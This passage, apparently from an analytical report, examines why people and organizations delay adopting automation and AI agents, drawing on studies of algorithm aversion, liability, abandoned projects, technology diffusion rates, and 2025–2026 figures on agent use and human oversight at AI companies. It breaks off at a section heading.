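Expertise can make people less willing to take advice, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. In another of these experiments, 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public made the same estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice, and with an algorithm's advice they ended up less accurate than the public. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing military officers, but it is weak evidence about whether officers would trust an autonomous weapon, which acts instead of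 advising and can kill people by mistake. The professionals' reluctance was not specific to algorithms, and the accuracy result rests on three forecasts. For one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

The kind of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, found that people favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to treat each case individually. If either condition was missing, they favored humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 64% of the time. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, a co-author of the meta-analysis, says people tend to favor AI for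 fraud detection but want a human for therapy and job interviews, where they want to be seen as individuals.

A second meta-analysis suggests that the aversion is fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 consumers and found that they preferred humans by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The preference was close to zero in the most recent years and weaker in more realistic experiments. Only 67 of the 440 results were measures of behavior, so most of the evidence is about what people said or felt.

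The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Lu and his colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for software, while the consumer study found that robots provoked the most negative responses. Different mixes of tasks may explain the disagreement, but until someone establishes the cause, neither result reliably predicts how people will respond to a particular machine.

### Handing whole tasks to AI agents

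In most of these experiments, a formula produced a number. An AI agent can book a flight or send a message itself, so using one means giving up more control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or professional work. Many were happy for the agent to do most of a task if they could stay involved or have the final say.

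Survey respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they feared losing the satisfaction of doing the task themselves. Privacy worries did not predict their preferences after controlling for other factors. All respondents had used AI before, so the survey probably missed some of the most reluctant people.

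Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. This is some of the most direct evidence that people want more control than the technology requires, although the experts may have underestimated what could go wrong.

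It is less clear whether people act on these preferences. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) notes that earlier research found a strong preference for machines that assist while a human stays in control. Its own experiment lets users choose whether to do an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, to record what they do as well as what they say.

### Who gets the blame

Researchers can test for blame asymmetry by asking people to judge the same human error with and without a machine involved. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. One version involved no AI. The others differed in what the AI had found and whether jurors learned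 how often it was wrong.

Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had spotted. This effect was smaller when jurors were told the AI's error rates, according to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The radiologist gained little protection when the AI had also missed the problem, according to the medical podcast Code & Cure.

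So jurors seem to have treated a doctor who agreed with a mistaken AI much like one who made the same mistake alone. In the earlier formula, a and b would be roughly equal, which is evidence against blame asymmetry in this setting. But the experiment did find that jurors penalized doctors for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI once their hospital has it, but also a reason not to want the hospital to adopt it, because it would create evidence of problems they had missed.

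However, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Attitudes may have changed since then, or people may object to a doctor consulting a computer without holding it against the doctor in a lawsuit.

A radiologist can reduce the blame by reviewing the scan a second time. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. In the formula, the second review increases v, the burden of checking, and reduces a, the decision-maker's share of the blame. A hospital that required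 a second review of every scan might lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

These mock jurors read a short description on their own, whereas a real jury hears from experts and argues about the verdict. They also judged the doctor who read the scan, and the experiments did not test how jurors would judge the administrator who often decides whether to buy the machine.

### Why professionals leave tools unused

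*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), by Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, reports 16 interviews with people in organizations that had already made AI tools available, so it concerns whether people routinely use tools they are allowed to use. Six interviews were in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Some were with researchers who worked closely with professionals in those fields. The team identified, but did not rank, four influences on whether people use a tool: their professional background, their view of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others.

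Journalists, lawyers and public health workers used AI to search and organize documents. Doctors seldom did, although searching patients' histories takes up much of their time. Some doubted that the tools were safe or added much. Some worried about malpractice, and one participant in medicine did not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away."

Some legal AI companies have offered to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors. But one participant pointed out that the client still holds the lawyer solely responsible. Another thought judges might avoid AI because a bad decision could hurt them in an election. A public-sector participant described something close to blame asymmetry: "If the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain."

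These remarks show that some professionals fear being blamed, but not how common that fear is. Only 16 of the 58 people the researchers contacted took part, and two lawyers are too few to represent their profession.

### Why organizations abandon AI projects

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected cases of abandoned AI systems from two sources and found nearly opposite rankings of the reasons for abandonment. They found 91 cases in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They also surveyed 28 people who develop or oversee AI systems. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five others they thought their organizations should have abandoned. The table leaves out those five. A case can have several reasons.

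| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Abandoned projects in the survey (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from people affected | 45 | 6 |
| Law or regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 11 |
| Organizational priorities and support | 10 | 8 |
| Cost, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different counts for some of the public incidents, but the order is almost the same.)

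The database exists to record harm and controversy, so it was bound to contain many ethical objections. About 85% of its cases were systems that organizations had already deployed. A project abandoned because of poor data is unlikely to get into the news. The survey is more likely to include such projects, but 12 cases from volunteers are far too few to estimate how common each reason is.

The survey cases are also weak evidence of available automation going unused. Because eleven of the 12 had problems in development, many probably failed the first test, which is that the machine can do the whole task. In some cases the organization also found it cheaper or easier to have an outside supplier do the work. Canceling an in-house project for that reason may mean adopting the supplier's automation.

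Organizations may also return to systems they have abandoned. Chappidi and Singh excluded many systems from the database because their owners had brought them back. Uber, for example, stopped using its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected their organizations to resume an abandoned project when they had more time or staff.

### What holds back agents in industry

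The reasons companies give for limiting AI agents are mostly technical. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about how they use AI in software development. Seven companies used only AI assistants, for tasks such as writing and explaining code. Four used agents for limited tasks, and one used several agents together in its regular work.

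The interviewees described four recurring problems, which the researchers did not rank. Agents could not find or handle all the relevant information, performed poorly on a company's private code and tools, and behaved too unpredictably to certify. Some companies had to use smaller, weaker models on their own computers because of confidentiality rules.

Four of the companies had experimental agents more advanced than those in regular use. One, which works under safety regulations, had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. It could not use them for safety work because it had to document the limits of their behavior, and nobody could establish those limits. This looks like a reasonable decision about an unproven system. A less regulated business might have put the same agents into use.

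Checking was a bottleneck at several companies. Tests could catch some faults in an agent's code, but a person still had to decide whether the code did what the company wanted. One safety-regulated company required two people to review it. Checking grows as agents produce more, so a faster agent may save little unless checking its output also takes less work. At another company, where people could check the results, an agent helped cut the time needed to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours.

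Ethical reasons matter more in organizations that exist to promote a cause. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 experts and leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations, conducted between March and May 2025. The interviewees described sustainability, neutrality and the trust of local communities as reasons to limit or reject AI. Even there, ethics was only one of five barriers, alongside institutional inertia, data problems, dependence on vendors, and difficulty turning trials into regular practice. Eleven of the 15 worked on the environment, so humanitarian groups may have different priorities.

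Across these studies, ethical objections usually rank below data, performance, cost and organizational problems, except in public controversies and in organizations with a social mission. This ranking may partly reflect who answered the questions. Software engineers see faulty code every day but may never hear why a lawyer or board member objected to a project.

### Stated reasons and actual decisions

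People may also give a reason that is easier to defend than the real one. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, raised concerns about misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh found that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining the model when explaining its withdrawal. The cost may have been the deciding reason or just the less embarrassing one. A company could also do the reverse and cite ethics when it cancels a project that was losing money.

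Experiments avoid this problem, but their participants decide alone and risk a few dollars at most. The results may therefore not apply to a committee whose most frightened member can veto the decision.

None of these studies measures how much delay each reason causes. An obstacle that every company mentions might delay each of them by a month, while one that a single interviewee mentions might keep a machine out of a hospital for ten years.

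## Collections of cases and data on adoption delays

Researchers have collected both lists of technologies that somebody declined to use and statistics on how fast technologies spread. Each kind of evidence leaves out cases that the other includes, so they give very different impressions of how common long delays are.

### Temptations that somebody resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which people passed up a valuable technology in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of ethical objections, risks to strangers, or other downsides that would not directly affect them.

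None of the three finished cases in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* involves automation, and the project's selection rule would exclude most automation delays. For example, AT&T kept its operators because of its own costs, and fighter pilots worried that a collision-avoidance system would interfere with their flying. The project can therefore show how norms stop a technology, but it is much less useful for studying other causes of delay.

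One is geoengineering, in which aircraft would release particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, although a large country acting for itself would gain only about $10 billion. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when a prominent journal editor broke the taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But opponents stopped both outdoor experiments that researchers had tried to run since 2010, and governments won't use the method without such experiments.

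The second case is nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, while Italy closed all its plants after a 1987 referendum. American regulators kept tightening their safety rules, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts' study of nuclear power estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year if cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity.

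The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa writes that such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

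Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have a lot of influence while a technology is young, and opponents go on citing a memorable accident for decades. Preventing use also slows improvement, because manufacturers learn to make things cheaply by making a lot of them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something good. This resembles blame asymmetry, except that it favors refusal whether or not a machine is involved.

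The main weakness, as Korzekwa acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have captured all this value. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer could not have charged for most of that benefit, so it may not have been very tempted. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to resist. Geoengineering is also a weaker precedent because it fails the first test for available technology, since nobody has demonstrated it outdoors.

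### Maas's 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has put together a much longer list. In an online comment, he described it as "about 160 candidate cases" of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which needed a lot more work. He rated each case subjectively for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to advanced AI.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, gives six reasons for long delays: nobody noticed the opportunity, the law was unclear, local culture favored something else, a government forbade the technology, officials fought among themselves, or earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere. It also covers technologies that governments considered or began and then dropped, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states have considered or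 undertaken.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they rarely hear about weapons that nobody built and easily assume afterward that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He thinks states have shown more restraint than their rational interests would predict, but he doesn't expect restraint over AI to be easy. Some of the abandoned technologies would have taken years to develop without earning anything along the way, or depended on a single institution, and he considers both conditions weak or absent for AI.

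Of the roughly 20 examples in the essay, about five are even loosely about automation: the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving; mechanized sawmills; early neural networks; OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network; and a 1980s Pentagon program to build "machines that think". Only the sawmill was clearly available to use. The flying shuttle's long delay came before its invention in 1733, and the other three were research or plans.

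According to Maas, English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Some Pentagon officials similarly misread Directive 3000.09 as a ban on autonomous weapons. In both cases, a clear official statement that no ban existed might have been enough to end the delay.

### Canceled systems in government

A third collection, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covers only automation. It contains 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, canceled or banned automated decision systems. These are programs that help or replace officials in making decisions, for example by flagging suspected benefit fraud.

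In 31 of the cases, about half, agencies were already using the system, so these are failures after adoption rather than delays before it. Another nine systems were dropped after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. The researchers classed these as pre-emptive, though some of the police forces affected may already have tried the technology.

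Most of the 61 decisions had several causes. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31, criticism or protest by civil society groups to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Doubts about effectiveness played a part in a larger share of these decisions than of the public controversies in Chappidi and Singh's database. This suggests that many of the systems in the 61 decisions failed the first test, and that stopping them was sensible.

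Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports, government documents and websites. They probably missed programs that offices quietly dropped after an uneventful pilot. Governments seldom publish registers of the automated systems they use, so nobody can say what share of those systems the 61 cases represent.

### Bad technology or restraint?

A technology may be on one of these lists simply because it was poor or too expensive, and this can be hard to judge. Maas argues that electric cars lost their equal share of the American market after 1900 because buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but a skeptic would say that the batteries weren't good enough.

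In the best data on why American car manufacturers chose gasoline over electricity, household electricity supply mattered more than price or range. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, studied records of more than 36,000 American car models. They explain in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that many households, especially outside cities, had no suitable electricity supply. Electric cars cost more than gasoline cars, but not more for the same performance, and in the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge, on average.

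The researchers estimate that electric cars would probably have come out ahead, particularly in cities, if the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, gives their possible market share as 68–79% if the grid had spread 20 years earlier. These figures come from a simulation and can't be checked against a real case, because no country had a grid that early. If they are roughly right, the electric car is an example of complementarity. Regardless of his views on masculinity, a farmer who had nowhere to charge an electric car was right not to buy one.

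Maas and AI Impacts could answer the skeptics by recording what each technology cost and how well it worked at the time, then comparing places that had the same technology but different rules. AI Impacts does some of this for nuclear power. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so the technology doesn't have to be as expensive as it is in America. But even at Korean construction costs, nuclear power would cost about as much as electricity from natural gas. This makes the temptation to build reactors smaller, because the $16 billion saving exists only if they replace coal.

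Without such data, Maas's warning about hindsight is inconclusive. Historians may well have dismissed some technologies that would have worked, but enthusiasts have also lamented the loss of many that would not have.

### What lists and histories leave out

A list of unused technologies cannot show how often organizations refuse good machines, even if every case on it is genuine, because it omits everything that people adopted quickly. Histories of successful technologies have the opposite fault, because they omit whatever nobody adopted. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies, uses the term "innovation bias" for scholars' habit of following technologies as they rise.

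Suppose that inventors demonstrate 100 useful machines. Organizations adopt 70 of them after five years and 20 after 40 years, and never adopt the other ten. A collector of delays would find 30 machines and might conclude that long waits are normal. A historian of machines in use would find 90, with an average delay of about 13 years, and would not learn that one machine in ten failed completely. (These numbers are invented.)

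Maas is right that many abandoned technologies left no record. But people also rarely write about purchases that caused no trouble, and there may be far more of those.

A fairer sample would follow every machine that reached a given point before the adoption decision, such as a successful demonstration. Grant's study of American drones came close, but he had to leave out secret programs. The services adopted six of the ten programs he studied.

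### How fast technologies spread

Economists have mostly studied technologies that succeeded. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which gave higher yields. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with it in each state:

share in year t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b is the speed of the change, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. States could therefore differ in when they started, how fast they changed and where they ended up.

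Griliches distinguished delays caused by the seed industry from delays caused by farmers. A hybrid that did well in Iowa might do badly elsewhere, so breeders had to develop suitable seed for each area, and companies had to start selling it there. Adoption started late where this supply was delayed. Farmers' decisions affected how fast hybrids spread and how widely they were eventually used, and both were greater where switching was more profitable. His later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), dates serious research to the first years of the twentieth century and large-scale commercial use to the early 1930s. For most of those three decades, farmers could not adopt hybrids because there was no suitable seed to buy.

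Studies of whole countries give much longer lags. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. An earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years and the median at 35. It also found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for a technology invented ten years later than another.

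*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives an average adoption delay of 41 years. The average was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 51 for telephones, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

Part of this decline comes from the way economists measure it. 4G began commercial service in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no recorded lag can exceed 14 years. Countries that take longer will raise the average when they adopt it. The researchers also dated 4G from its commercial launch but solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, which makes 4G adoption look faster by comparison. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies invented before 1950, which countries had much longer to adopt, so at least some of the acceleration is probably real.

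These averages also exclude failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their average of 41 years can't show how likely it is that a new machine will be widely adopted.

### Why a country's lag is not an organization's

The national figures don't record individual organizations' decisions. Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve. In their model, growth slows as a technology becomes established, so a country whose growth is slowing quickly probably started recently. They discarded the results for 394 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, where this method put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

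A national lag includes the time engineers took to make an invention useful and the time it took to reach the country. The lag may also end long before most organizations have adopted the invention. The automatic telephone exchange reached its first American town three years after its invention, but AT&T took almost 90 years to replace its last manual exchange.

Use can remain low even after a technology arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, while falling further behind in how widely they used them. Forecasting when a typical hospital will use a machine therefore requires data on hospitals.

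### Counting cases that have not ended

In any such data, some organizations will not have adopted the machine when the study ends. Leaving them out makes adoption look too fast, but counting them as permanent refusals is also wrong, since they may adopt the next year. Researchers usually solve this by estimating a hazard rate, the chance that an organization without the machine will adopt it in the coming year. The simplest estimate divides the number of adoptions by the total years that all organizations, including those that have not adopted, spent without the machine.

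The figures in this table are illustrative. They describe six organizations that could buy the same machine, which began to work well enough ten years after its invention.

| Organization | Years since invention | Years since adequate performance | Years since it became profitable there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 2 | Adopted |
| B | 15 | 5 | 4 | Adopted |
| C | 18 | 8 | 3 | Adopted |
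| D | 25 | 15 | 5 | Adopted |
| E | 35 | 25 | 6 | Still waiting |
| F | 35 | 25 | 0 | Still waiting |
| Total years | 140 | 80 | 20 | 4 adoptions |
| Hazard rate | 2.9% | 5% | 20% | |

If the count starts when the machine worked well enough, the four adopters waited a total of 30 years, which implies a hazard rate of 13% a year. Including E and F raises the total to 80 years and lowers the rate to 5%. About three-quarters of organizations would adopt within ten years at the higher rate, compared with about 40% at the lower rate.

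The estimate rests on only four adoptions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13% a year. The rate may also change over time. During the first ten years, three organizations adopted in 45 years of combined waiting, a rate of 6.7% a year. After that, the rate was 2.9%. The remaining organizations may have lost interest, or the keenest may have bought first, leaving the reluctant ones.

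The calculation assumes that researchers would have found each organization whether or not it adopted. Suppose instead that a historian noticed F only because it still had no machine after 20 years. F's first 20 years should then be left out, because the historian would not have noticed F if it had adopted during them. This reduces the total to 60 years and raises the hazard rate from 5% to 6.7%. Lists of famous delays include many cases like F, so a hazard rate calculated from them without this correction will be too low.

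### When the clock starts

If the count starts at invention, the same six histories give a hazard rate of 2.9% a year, and half the organizations would adopt within about 24 years. If it starts when the machine became profitable for each organization, the rate is 20%, and half would adopt within about 3 years. The first count includes ten years when the machine wasn't good enough to buy, and the second excludes F, which has never had a financial reason to buy it.

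Lags in real data are just as sensitive to the chosen start date. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. If they had counted from 1900, when American manufacturers were already producing electric cars, the lag would have been about 110 years. They count tractors from 1892 and find a lag of 65 years. But early tractors would have crushed a growing corn crop, and corn farmers had no suitable model until the general-purpose designs of the 1930s. Counting from then would cut the lag to about 25 years.

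The right date to start measuring a delay from depends on the question. For a forecast about something that exists only in a laboratory, the count should start at invention. If the machine already does the whole job, as some AI agents may, it should start when performance became adequate. To measure how long obstacles delay a machine that is worth using, the count should start when the machine became profitable, but that date is the hardest to find. Company accounts may not survive, and the machine may pay for itself in a large city decades before it does in a village. A historian who treats the first purchases as evidence that the machine had become profitable will find almost no delay, however long the organizations had waited.

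## How far AI agents are used in 2025 and 2026

AI companies are a good place to look for a gap between what agents can do and what people let them do, because their employees get the newest models first and understand how they work. If these employees still do a task themselves, ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the reason.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its researchers' coding agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by the kind of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training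 runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise isn't purely due to better agents. For example, if researchers gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, the overall success rate would be 52%. With three parts monitoring code to one part serving code, the same agents would succeed about 66% of the time.

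An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and a failed attempt saves nothing. At March's 23% success rate, the agent saves an average of 41 minutes per attempt, not counting the time spent checking its work. At October's 46%, it saves 83 minutes. If checking took an hour, using the agent would have wasted time in March but saved time in October.

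OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The agents' daily running time averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI had reported a figure of 3.1 workdays in September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says that figure measures how much work people delegate, rather than how many researchers the agents could replace. The total also includes time agents spend on approaches that fail.

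Use also varies widely within the company. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, or 9.6 times as much, up from about 7.6 times in September. More expensive models and bigger jobs could explain much of this spread, but a company-wide ban or spending limit would not produce it.

The researchers said they valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version.

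### Code at Google and research at Anthropic

Google's coding looks more automated when measured by how much code AI writes than by how many changes it makes without human help. AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, and human developers then reviewed it. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute.

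Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

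Both accounts could be right if AI speeds up many steps while the slowest ones still limit the overall speed, or if the acceleration came after the October assessment. The interview is weaker evidence, because a laboratory's chief has an interest in making its new models sound impressive. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but a company can develop several versions at the same time, so the release schedule doesn't show how fast the research went. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would keep overseeing the process.

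Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude model "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by how long they would take people. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate.

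| Company | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated 2–4 hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Delegated 4–8 hour tasks completed unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Google | New code that AI wrote and people reviewed | 25% (October 2024) | 75% (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes without human steering or contribution | Not given | About 12% (October 2026) |
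| Anthropic | AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's success rates leave out the work researchers kept for themselves, while Anthropic's figure covers research work as a whole. All the figures come from companies with an interest in how capable their models appear.

METR, an outside evaluation group, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

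### Missing capability or a brake?

Most of the gap at OpenAI seems to be due to agents' limited capability. Researchers had already given agents the tasks in the company's figures, so they weren't refusing to use agents for that work. Agents also needed help with tasks they completed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that from January to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

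Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. A researcher might step in because the agent was about to fail, or because they preferred a different approach. OpenAI could estimate how many interventions were needed by asking researchers not to intervene in a random sample of low-risk tasks and counting how many failed. Without such a test, its figures may understate what the agents could do by themselves.

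Independent tests also show that agents still lack some of the abilities that research requires. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents tried to discover a new training method that would match one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single method, and agents may do better on others. Their abilities are also changing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR that these abilities were becoming harder to measure, which makes any unused capability harder to estimate.

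Google has people review AI-written code whether or not it contains a mistake. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Google engineer Boonstra (2026) says that the bottleneck has moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software development research program DORA, calls the time spent on this work a "verification tax". In DORA's 2025 survey, 30% of developers had little or no trust in AI-written code.

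Review is worth the time if it often finds serious faults. But if reviewers keep approving changes untouched and the company still requires the checks, review needlessly slows the use of agents. The share of AI-written changes that reviewers send back, broken down by type of change, would help show which is the case. For now, the 88% of changes that involved a person is an upper limit on the effect of caution, since many of those changes must have needed the person.

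Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, but Google has let some DeepMind employees use Anthropic's Claude Code, a decision that reportedly caused friction among the staff. The restriction was a barrier for other engineers who wanted Claude Code, although Google may have had good reasons for it, such as keeping its code confidential and testing its own product.

Managers can also push employees to use agents more than they would choose to. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the last quarter of 2025. Where such targets exist, high usage may partly reflect employees' wish to please their managers.

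### Surveys of ordinary businesses

Official surveys show much lower use outside the AI companies. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large businesses and 17% among small ones. In the United States, the Census Bureau's business survey found that 3.7% of businesses used AI in the fall of 2023 and just under 10% did in August 2025.

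The share of American businesses that reported using AI then rose to about 17% within months, largely because the Census Bureau changed its question. The bureau had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and later asked whether it used AI in any business function. An office that used a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

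Large businesses can spread the cost of reorganizing over more tasks, but they are also more likely to have at least one employee who uses AI. If each employee independently had a 2% chance of using it, 18% of businesses with ten employees would have a user, compared with 87% of those with 100. The difference between large and small businesses in Eurostat's figures could therefore arise even if their employees were equally likely to use AI.

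Neither survey's headline figure measures how much work agents do. A business whose agents process every invoice counts the same as one where somebody occasionally asks a chatbot a question. The surveys are useful for checking claims that everyone has adopted AI, but they can't measure how much autonomy businesses give it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the share of sessions with no manual approval roughly doubled as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from keeping a human in the loop toward supervised operation.

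People may let agents act without approval because they trust them more, but also because approval takes time. If an agent performs 200 actions during a task and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take 33 minutes. Someone running four such agents at once would spend more than two hours on approvals. For more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, so many of them could hardly have read every request.

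For agents that businesses built on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude judge this from fragments of activity, so it could not always see what happened elsewhere in a customer's system. If the estimates are roughly right, businesses mostly gave agents autonomy where somebody could undo a mistake.

### Restrictions in 2026

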